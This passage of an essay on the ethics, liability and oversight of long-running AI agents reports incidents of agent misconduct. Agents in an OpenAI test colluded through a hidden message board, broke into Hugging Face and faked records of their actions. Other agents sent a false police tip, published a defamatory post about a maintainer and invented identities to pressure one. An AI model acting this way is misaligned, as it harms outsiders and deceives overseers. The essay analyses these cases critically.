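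If the charity's director recognized each harmful action she saw at the same 39% rate, her 5% sample would have about a 6% chance of exposing at least one of the three, instead of 14%. Reading the entire log would give her a 6% chance of catching all three. These numbers are only illustrative, since donor records differ from Python functions, but they show why hours of review can catch less than expected.

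Supervision can improve with feedback. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out. Skill in Python also helped, but experience with AI agents did not. A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

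Anthropic's data on Claude Code cover far more people, but in much less detail. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. It argues that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

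That is sensible, though incomplete, and the experiments above support it. But Anthropic sells the product, and users don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. They interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The median turn lasted 45 seconds and only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes, so the data, which end in early 2026, are weak evidence about jobs that last for days. People also seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder to follow. On the public interface, they had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

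*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while they are still configuring and planning the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, and that developers of these tools make mistakes easy to undo. The charity's supervisor might spend ten minutes on Monday agreeing what counts as a duplicate, keep a copy of the old database that the agent can't change, check the merge rule before it runs on four thousand records, and require approval for anything sent outside the office. Mitchell and colleagues would add breaks and rotation for reviewers, and planted errors to test whether they are still paying attention. Nobody has yet tested these measures together on tasks lasting several days.

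### The case against full autonomy

If supervision is this weak, one response is to delegate less. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels according to how much the model decides.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
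| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, from accuracy to privacy. Helpfulness and efficiency can improve, but risks to safety, security and privacy grow because the system makes more choices that nobody foresaw and early errors contribute to later ones. At the highest level of autonomy, a system could write code that overrides the limits people set, so the harm it could do is unbounded. The researchers find no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides, and conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They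 accept less autonomous agents, whose benefits may outweigh their risks, according to Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025).

The paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent's constraints matter more than whether it writes code. An agent confined to one folder with no way to send email would fall short of that definition. Read literally, though, the table puts the charity's agent at the top because it wrote and ran a program to reconcile the column names, and it puts every ordinary coding agent there too.

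Critics can point out that people make mistakes too and may be a poor safeguard. But Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The people in Yan's study did less well, but a reviewer who catches four in ten harmful actions is still worth having if the harm is grave, as long as nobody relaxes the other safeguards because of her.

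Delegation also has benefits, and a small charity may have nobody free to keep approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a blind person through busy staircases. Asking that person to confirm each step would defeat the purpose. This is a good reason to give an agent a lot of autonomy, but it doesn't justify building one that its user can't stop.

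The most persuasive reply is that limits should depend on what is at stake. Giving an agent more control over a given job probably does add risk, but a job done with high autonomy can carry much less risk than a different job done with little. Anthropic had Claude score agents' actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. The missile computers of 1980 would have scored low for autonomy, but they were alarming because of what they were connected to.

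But the stakes can change during a job. Moving the charity's records looked like clerical work on Monday, but by Wednesday it involved people's medical histories. A limit based on stakes only holds if the agent can't reach more sensitive material without someone's permission, which means deciding in advance which files, accounts and people it can reach.

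## Who is responsible when a long-running agent causes harm

Limits on access sometimes fail. Suppose the charity's agent loses track of the ban on contacting donors, and on Thursday it emails the older Mr Okafor to check his details and mentions an illness from the volunteers' notes. His son reads the email. Mr Okafor wants to know who is to blame, and everyone involved has a defence worth considering. The director banned all contact with donors. The company that trained the model has never heard of the charity. The firm that wrote the harness kept the agent's notes short because long ones cost more.

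### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame, namely control and knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets that test. The manufacturer answers for defects, and a user who runs the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results.
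3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict or control everything it does.
4. Some of the harm that learning machines cause is therefore nobody's fault.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to a business, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Insurance and taxes already spread the cost of some accidents that are nobody's fault.

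Most of today's agents don't learn in quite this sense, because the model stays fixed while it works. But an agent's notes and files grow, and within a few days they contain a lot that nobody knew when it started. The agent's behavior depends on them much as the lift's depends on its passengers, so it is still hard to predict.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander can't control which target it chooses, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths. For milder harms, most people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

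The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about blame that falls on the wrong person. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), she compared the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. A director who clicks "approve" four thousand times is an obvious candidate for this role. If the software gave her no practical way to read the requests, it would be unfair to blame her for what she missed. She would deserve some blame, though, if she knew that and chose the arrangement anyway because it looked careful.

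### Foresight and contributors over a long task

An agent that makes only 20 decisions with two options each can take more than a million (2²⁰) different courses, so nobody could have predicted that particular email to Mr Okafor.

But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Anyone who gives an agent an email account and ten years of donor records can predict that it might send something private to the wrong person. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting is to blame even if she couldn't have predicted which cyclist she would hit. Matthias replied in a footnote that a statistical forecast doesn't guarantee against a particular error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. That reply seems too hasty, because we often blame people for taking unreasonable risks. A true responsibility gap requires a kind of harm that no sensible person would have expected,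 and such harms are rarer than unpredictable acts.

Long tasks also involve more people, which makes blame harder to assign even when the harm was foreseeable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that this "problem of many hands" can arise in bureaucracies and companies even without machine learning. At the charity, the volunteers typed the notes, the director chose the agent, and perhaps a colleague connected it to the office email on Tuesday to save time. Each did something fairly harmless, and none of them knew what the others had done.

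Even a short job can divide responsibility. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. He hadn't asked it to hack anything, though he had asked for something that was hard to get fairly.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people take on responsibility when they choose to use an agent. The director can't control each email, but she can decide whether to hand over the job, and she knows she won't be able to predict what the agent does. Matthias himself thinks that users of ordinary machines accept responsibility by switching them on. It is not obvious why they should accept less when they know the machine is unpredictable.

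This reply works better as a reason to compensate people than as a reason to blame anyone. Two directors who hand over the same job with the same precautions make the same choice, even if only one ends up with a furious donor. Blaming the unlucky director much more than her colleague would be harsh. It is much less harsh to expect her charity to apologise and pay, because it chose the risk and stood to gain from it, and Mr Okafor did neither. The reply is also weaker if nobody told her that agents can forget instructions.

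In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that no such gap exists, because responsibility takes several forms. We can judge what an act reveals about someone's character, demand their reasons, or impose a penalty, and if one of these is inappropriate, another usually fits. The director may deserve no penalty for the email, but Mr Okafor can still ask her to explain why an agent had access to his medical history. Tigard is right that blame is only one form of responsibility, but a victim who wants somebody punished may get an explanation instead, and could reasonably find that inadequate.

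Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that responsibility takes several forms, but conclude that there are several gaps. The examples below are theirs, and the remedies are some obvious candidates.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | A car crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Clear duties and a rule about who pays |
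| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with AI | Systems and records that people can interpret |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI | Access for auditors and courts |
| Active responsibility | People able and willing to prevent harm | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | Training, and authority to stop the work |

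A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If a law made the charity's insurer pay Mr Okafor, that wouldn't explain why the agent wrote to him. He could learn the reason from a perfect log but would get no compensation from it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise people who expect better software or new liability rules to solve the whole problem. They propose designing organisations and technology together for meaningful human control.

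### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target using one specified flaw, and its instructions said that any other method would fail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

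OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Early accounts had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

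OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem connected to the test.

OpenAI had several warnings. A paper on ExploitGym, published on 11 May with co-authors from OpenAI, described agents looking beyond the flaw they were assigned, as *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's hidden answers, but 90 didn't count because it used a flaw other than the one assigned. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were using such a board. The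 on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents set up a new board the day after the tests resumed, and the main attack followed between 11 and 13 July.

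Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in. OpenAI had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

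### How the theories divide the blame

The researchers who designed ExploitGym bear little blame on any of these views. They didn't control how OpenAI ran the test, and their paper had reported that agents strayed. They are most open to blame under Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's idea of active responsibility, since designers who suspect that many tasks are impossible should give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to stop among the causes, but it could have added one itself.

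OpenAI bears by far the largest share of responsibility. On Matthias's premises, it escapes blame only for what it couldn't foresee or control. Perhaps nobody there predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had repeatedly seen agents get around the limits of their tests. If responsibility comes from choosing to use the agents, OpenAI is even more clearly responsible, because it weakened the safeguards and restarted the tests after its agents had caused an outage. On Tigard's view, the company can explain itself, pay for the damage and change its practices, regardless of what anyone could have predicted. Sparrow's argument suggests that somebody should have agreed to answer for the agents before the tests began.

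Naming a responsible person inside the company is much harder. Some staff had seen the message board, and others had the authority to keep the tests switched off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition fails when knowledge and authority are split like this. The on-call staff of 27 June could easily become the crumple zone, since their advice is on record and turned out badly. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to raise concerns and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were little help to them.

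Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which might seem a reason to blame them. Some refused to take part and left. One stopped because it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A person who did that would be guilty. But METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a single research model, so it makes more sense to treat them as one badly trained system than as 700 culprits, and OpenAI trained that system. Matthias would attribute the conduct to the machine but say nobody is to blame for it, and Sparrow would add that punishing the machine is pointless. OpenAI has locked the model away, which protects other people but isn't a punishment in any ordinary sense. On Tigard's broader view, it might count as a very limited way of holding the model to account.

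Hugging Face deserves hardly any blame for being attacked. The agents got in with login details that some of its users had exposed publicly, then exploited previously unknown flaws in its systems. Weaknesses in a victim's security don't excuse an attack. But Hugging Face does owe its customers reasonable security, and a customer whose data leaked could fairly ask what the company had done to protect them.

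The incident also shows how hard it can be to give a reliable account of what happened. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some records of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

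### Negligence and employers' liability

Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, so a court may never rule on this incident. If he did sue in the United States, he would most likely claim negligence. That requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

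The main dispute would be about what was reasonable. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. OpenAI already had its monitoring software, so B was mostly the cost of running it on one more set of tests. P is harder to estimate, but it looks higher after a security alert and an outage than it did in April.

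In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubted that OpenAI was negligent, arguing that weakening the safeguards wasn't clearly unreasonable given what the company knew and the value of testing a less restricted model. But he wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the May sightings and the June alert, which make a negligence claim considerably stronger. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo warns that later defendants will find it even harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an incident. A new California law already stops companies from escaping liability by blaming the AI itself, though they can still argue that others share the responsibility.

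A criminal case looks weaker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires intentional access, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Schneier asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges under the act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet. The student was convicted, but he had deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers.

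If a human OpenAI employee had done the same thing, Hugging Face wouldn't need to prove that OpenAI was careless. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them well. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. AI agents aren't employees, and the law doesn't treat them as able to commit such wrongs. Weil thinks that if it did, OpenAI would probably be liable, because its agents were pursuing the high score it had asked them to get.

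That rule would work badly for agents that drift from their assigned tasks. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords for the group, and others risked failing the test to help the rest cheat. OpenAI could argue that these agents had abandoned their assigned work. The further an agent drifted from its task, the stronger its developer's defence would be, which could weaken the victim's claim.

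Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, which stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove what a careful AI company does, which matters because the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability could discourage tests that make AI safer, but if a developer keeps the benefits of a test, it seems better for the developer to pay for any resulting harm than for a stranger to bear it.

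No form of liability works well if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Weil would require insurance and add punitive damages after smaller incidents to reflect the risk of disasters too large to insure.

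### Product liability in Europe

The European Union applies strict liability to defective products and is extending it to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that AI systems count as products under the directive, including those supplied over the internet. Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anybody was careless. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume a defect if it does not.

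Part of the directive covers a case almost exactly like Matthias's lift. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment when they decide whether it is defective. The manufacturer of a machine that rewrites its own rules therefore can't disclaim responsibility for the results.

However, only natural persons can claim, which rules out Hugging Face and the charity. OpenAI had also never put its research model on the market. Mr Okafor could in principle claim if the email caused him a medically recognised psychological injury and he could show that a memory which drops instructions is a defect. Embarrassment alone probably wouldn't be enough.

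He might also have to wait for his country to pass its own law. In June, ten member states had published draft legislation and only Hungary had passed any, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had not published a draft on 4 December, though its government had said it would meet the deadline.

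A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses too. Proposed in 2022, it aimed to make it easier to prove that somebody's carelessness with AI had caused harm. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, amid a wider retreat from regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). If an agent breaks into a European company's systems, the company must therefore rely mostly on its country's ordinary negligence law, with the difficulties of proof that Weil describes.

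### Legal personhood for agents

If nobody else can be held responsible, perhaps the agent could be. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. There is a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though they have no feelings. An agent with its own insurance fund could pay Mr Okafor without anybody having to work out which of five people was at fault.

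But someone would have to provide the money, and a law could simply require the developer or user to buy the insurance. It is also unclear who the person would be. The agents on the message board were mostly copies of one model, and each existed only for the length of its run, so a court would have to decide whether it was dealing with one defendant or hundreds. The most serious worry is that a developer could give its riskiest work to an agent with few assets and leave victims to sue the agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that new legal categories may do little to keep people morally responsible for what AI does.

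Pope Leo XIV made a related objection in October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported. His objection is strong against any form of personhood that lets an agent's liability replace its developer's, but weaker against the narrower change Weil discusses, in which the law would recognise that an agent can commit a wrong so that its developer has to pay for it.

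## People who bear the effects without having agreed to them

Mr Okafor gave money to a charity, and its AI agent later emailed him about his illness. He is a third party, someone affected by an agent who is neither its principal nor its developer. Even if somebody compensates him, he could fairly complain that nobody asked him before taking the risk. The same job could affect other third parties. If the agent looks up thousands of addresses on a free website, the site's owner pays for the traffic. If the charity would otherwise have hired a temp, she loses a week's wages.

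The director's consent doesn't settle any of this, because consent only gives up claims that belong to the person who gives it. She can risk the charity's files, since they are the charity's to risk, but she can't waive Mr Okafor's privacy on his behalf. An agent can therefore stay within its mandate and still wrong an outsider.

Ethical evaluations of agents tend to start from the user. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, defines respect for autonomy as preserving the user's control. It covers outsiders under other criteria, such as whether an agent discloses what it is and avoids deceiving people to finish a job. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a popular program for running agents on one's own computer, addresses more directly whether the people affected know about the agent and have consented.

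### Three agents that reached outsiders

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police appeal for information about an unsolved murder. The agent submitted a tip, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

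Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), says the cases it covers had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the outcome, but it's true because the tip to the police ended up in a spam folder, for reasons they didn't explain. Had it reached a detective, it would have harmed the investigation, a grieving family and perhaps a man who lived on that street. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but a detective reading the tip couldn't have known that. People can't object or correct the record if they don't know that an agent has acted on them, and the police learned of the tip only on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay unacceptable.

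In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes a dispute with an AI agent in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set that task aside to help beginners learn. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. A news site also covered the story using quotations from him that an AI had invented.

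The attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity by the agent. Its anonymous operator later said that they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, and that when the agent told them about a comment, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality contained an instruction not to stand down and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These are only his estimates. Which explanation is correct matters a great deal for judging the operator, but much less to the target, who had not agreed to any of it.

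Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caused the third case while testing models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented online identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

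### When is it fair to impose a risk?

Nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, so a ban on all imposed risk would be absurd. Three views of which risks people may impose on others lead to different conclusions about the charity's agent.

One view requires consent from everyone at risk. This respects Mr Okafor, whose medical history is his own business, but it also gives every donor a veto. If the charity has 4,000 donors and each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. Almost no large job could go ahead under this rule, with or without AI.

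Another view is that we should weigh the total expected benefits against the total expected harms. Say the agent saves the charity £6,000 of staff time, with a 2% chance of exposing somebody's illness, a harm we might put at £50,000. The expected harm is £1,000, so the job goes ahead. But this calculation ignores who gains and who suffers. The charity saves the money, while a donor bears the risk of having his illness exposed.

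The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a third view in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He starts from the presumption that nobody may expose you to risk, but makes an exception if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too, and even people who don't drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

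The donors gain a little, because a charity that spends less on administration can do more of what they gave money for. But donors whose records mention an illness bear nearly all the privacy risk for the same small gain. Removing those mentions before the job starts would fix most of this unfairness. The remaining risk would be small and fairly evenly spread, and I doubt many donors could reasonably object to it.

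Hansson's test seems the best of the three, and it explains what was wrong with MJ Rathbun's set-up better than adding up harms and benefits does. The operator stayed anonymous and protected their own data by running the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts. None of these precautions protected the maintainers, and matplotlib had publicly said that it didn't want unsupervised contributions.

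AISI's test is harder to judge. Open-source maintainers probably benefit when a public body finds out what dangerous models can do. But the maintainer whom the agent pressured bore a risk that others didn't, and AISI might have learned nearly as much from a simulated project. If the test had to run on the live internet, AISI needed to monitor it much more closely than an ordinary test.

Critics can reasonably object that this argument depends on what "fair" means, and that somebody has to decide that, preferably with the people affected having a say. New technologies also arrive before any fair system exists for them. The first motorists had no licences or compulsory insurance, and a strict reading of Hansson might have kept them off the road. A reasonable answer is to start with people who have agreed, such as software projects that welcome agents, and to create the equivalent of number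 plates before using agents more widely. Shambaugh asks for similar rules that would identify agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable. A label saying "AI" isn't enough, since he already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent but couldn't find out whose it was.

### The worker whose task the agent takes

The temp who didn't get the charity's job has a weaker complaint than Mr Okafor. A new café doesn't need the old café's permission to take its customers, and most of us gain from a system that lets businesses compete. But Hansson's standard requires that system to leave the losers with decent prospects.

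You can't tell from a single task whether agents displace workers. Suppose 5,000 charities each use an agent to save a week of temporary work. Together, that is about a year of full-time work for a hundred people, though no director dismissed anyone and each would be right to say that her own decision made hardly any difference.

Economists look for such effects by ranking occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or already does. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, who measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for, found no systematic rise in unemployment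 among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They did find that the rate at which young people started new jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by about 14%, though this result was only just distinguishable from chance.

These findings fit together if employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than sacking people. They don't prove that AI is the cause, since technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose. I wouldn't take much comfort from the flat unemployment rate, because it can miss the damage when a graduate gives up looking for work and returns to university. Exposure to AI is also a crude guide to job losses, since an exposed task may disappear or become cheap enough that customers want more of it. Both studies mostly cover years when people used chatbots, so they are weak evidence about agents that can finish a week's work.

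*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year once agents are in wide use. Whether the exchange is fair to people whose work the agents do depends on how much of that gain reaches them, which a forecast of the total doesn't show.

### One person with very many agents

One agent can make a person more productive, but ten thousand can give that person a kind of power that used to require an organisation. Shambaugh notes that a malicious person could once ruin a few lives at a time, but now could affect thousands by using a hundred agents to publish false stories.

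Organisations also contain people who can refuse. A company that wanted to smear 500 critics needed staff to write the smears, and some of them would object, resign or talk to a journalist. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI that could replace those people would remove this check. Agents sometimes refuse too, as a few did during the attack on Hugging Face. But copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so if one copy follows a harmful instruction, most of the others may too.

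The best counterargument is that cheap agents spread expertise that only the rich could buy. The charity in the example could never have afforded a database consultant for a week. There is some evidence that AI helps less skilled workers most. In "Generative AI at Work" (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, and novice and low-skilled workers resolved 34% more. The assistant only suggested replies, so the result may not carry over to agents that do the whole job.

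I find this argument convincing when one person's gain doesn't depend on another's loss. A better database at one charity doesn't harm other charities. The argument is weaker when the parties are opponents. A tenant with an agent can at last write a competent answer to an eviction notice, but her landlord's agents can send a thousand notices and appeal every decision. The agents may also differ in quality. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that well-governed agents may go mainly to people who can pay, leaving others with systems that have weaker containment and consent and are harder to audit. A small charity on a cheap plan could then get an agent that forgets its instructions, and its donors would bear the consequences.

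### Could the agent itself be owed anything?

MJ Rathbun's post accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The charge makes sense only if rejecting an agent's work can wrong the agent. Philosophers have a serious argument about when that might be true, though it sounds silly in this case.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) examines whether AI systems could be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. It describes two possible grounds for that status. The familiar one is consciousness, since it matters how we treat a system if it can feel. The other is robust agency, roughly the ability to set and pursue goals based on one's own beliefs and desires. The argument from agency assumes that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood even without feelings, and adds that certain kinds of planning and reasoning, which AI systems may soon have, may be enough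 for robust agency. The paper concludes that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon matter morally. It doesn't claim that any existing system does, and it acknowledges that the argument from agency rests on a more controversial premise than the one from consciousness.

If your life goes well when you get what you want, failing to get it can be bad for you even if you never feel the loss. A novelist whose last manuscript burns after her death arguably suffers such a loss. "AI Wellbeing" (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues on similar grounds that some agents built on language models may already have wellbeing. One objection is that the novelist could feel things when she formed her wish. Another is that companies also pursue goals for decades, yet few people think a failed merger wrongs the company apart from the people in it.

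Persistent goals make a long-horizon agent a better candidate for having interests that can be frustrated than a chatbot running on the same model. A chatbot finishes its answer in seconds, which leaves little to frustrate. The charity's agent pursues one aim from Monday to Friday, changes its plans when they fail and traces a missing £312, so switching it off on Wednesday would at least cut something short.

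But the persistence may be shallower than it looks. In "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto" (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns of the illusion that a user is talking to one continuing companion, when separate runs of a model produce each reply. An agent's harness could strengthen that illusion. MJ Rathbun's personality file described the agent's files as its memory and "how you persist", but anyone with access could rewrite them. The charity's agent lost the ban on contacting donors when a summary left it out. If a goal can disappear like that without resistance, it is hard to call it the agent's own. The evidence would be better if an agent kept its aims when its notes changed and could give reasons for keeping or dropping them, but this would also make it harder for its principal to correct.

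A small chance that agents matter morally can justify modest precautions. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it releases, so that retiring one needn't be final. An operator could likewise keep an agent's files after stopping it. But none of this entitles an agent to keep running while it harms someone. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down and asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to keep the agent's account as a public record. The request to shut it down would have been fair even if the agent had interests, because we also stop people who defame others, and people certainly have interests.

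## How investment and competition raise the cost of stopping

Shutting down MJ Rathbun would have cost its operator almost nothing. Stopping is much more expensive for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, because it owes suppliers money for years ahead and could lose customers to rivals. It may therefore carry on even if its leaders would rather slow down.

### What investors are paying for

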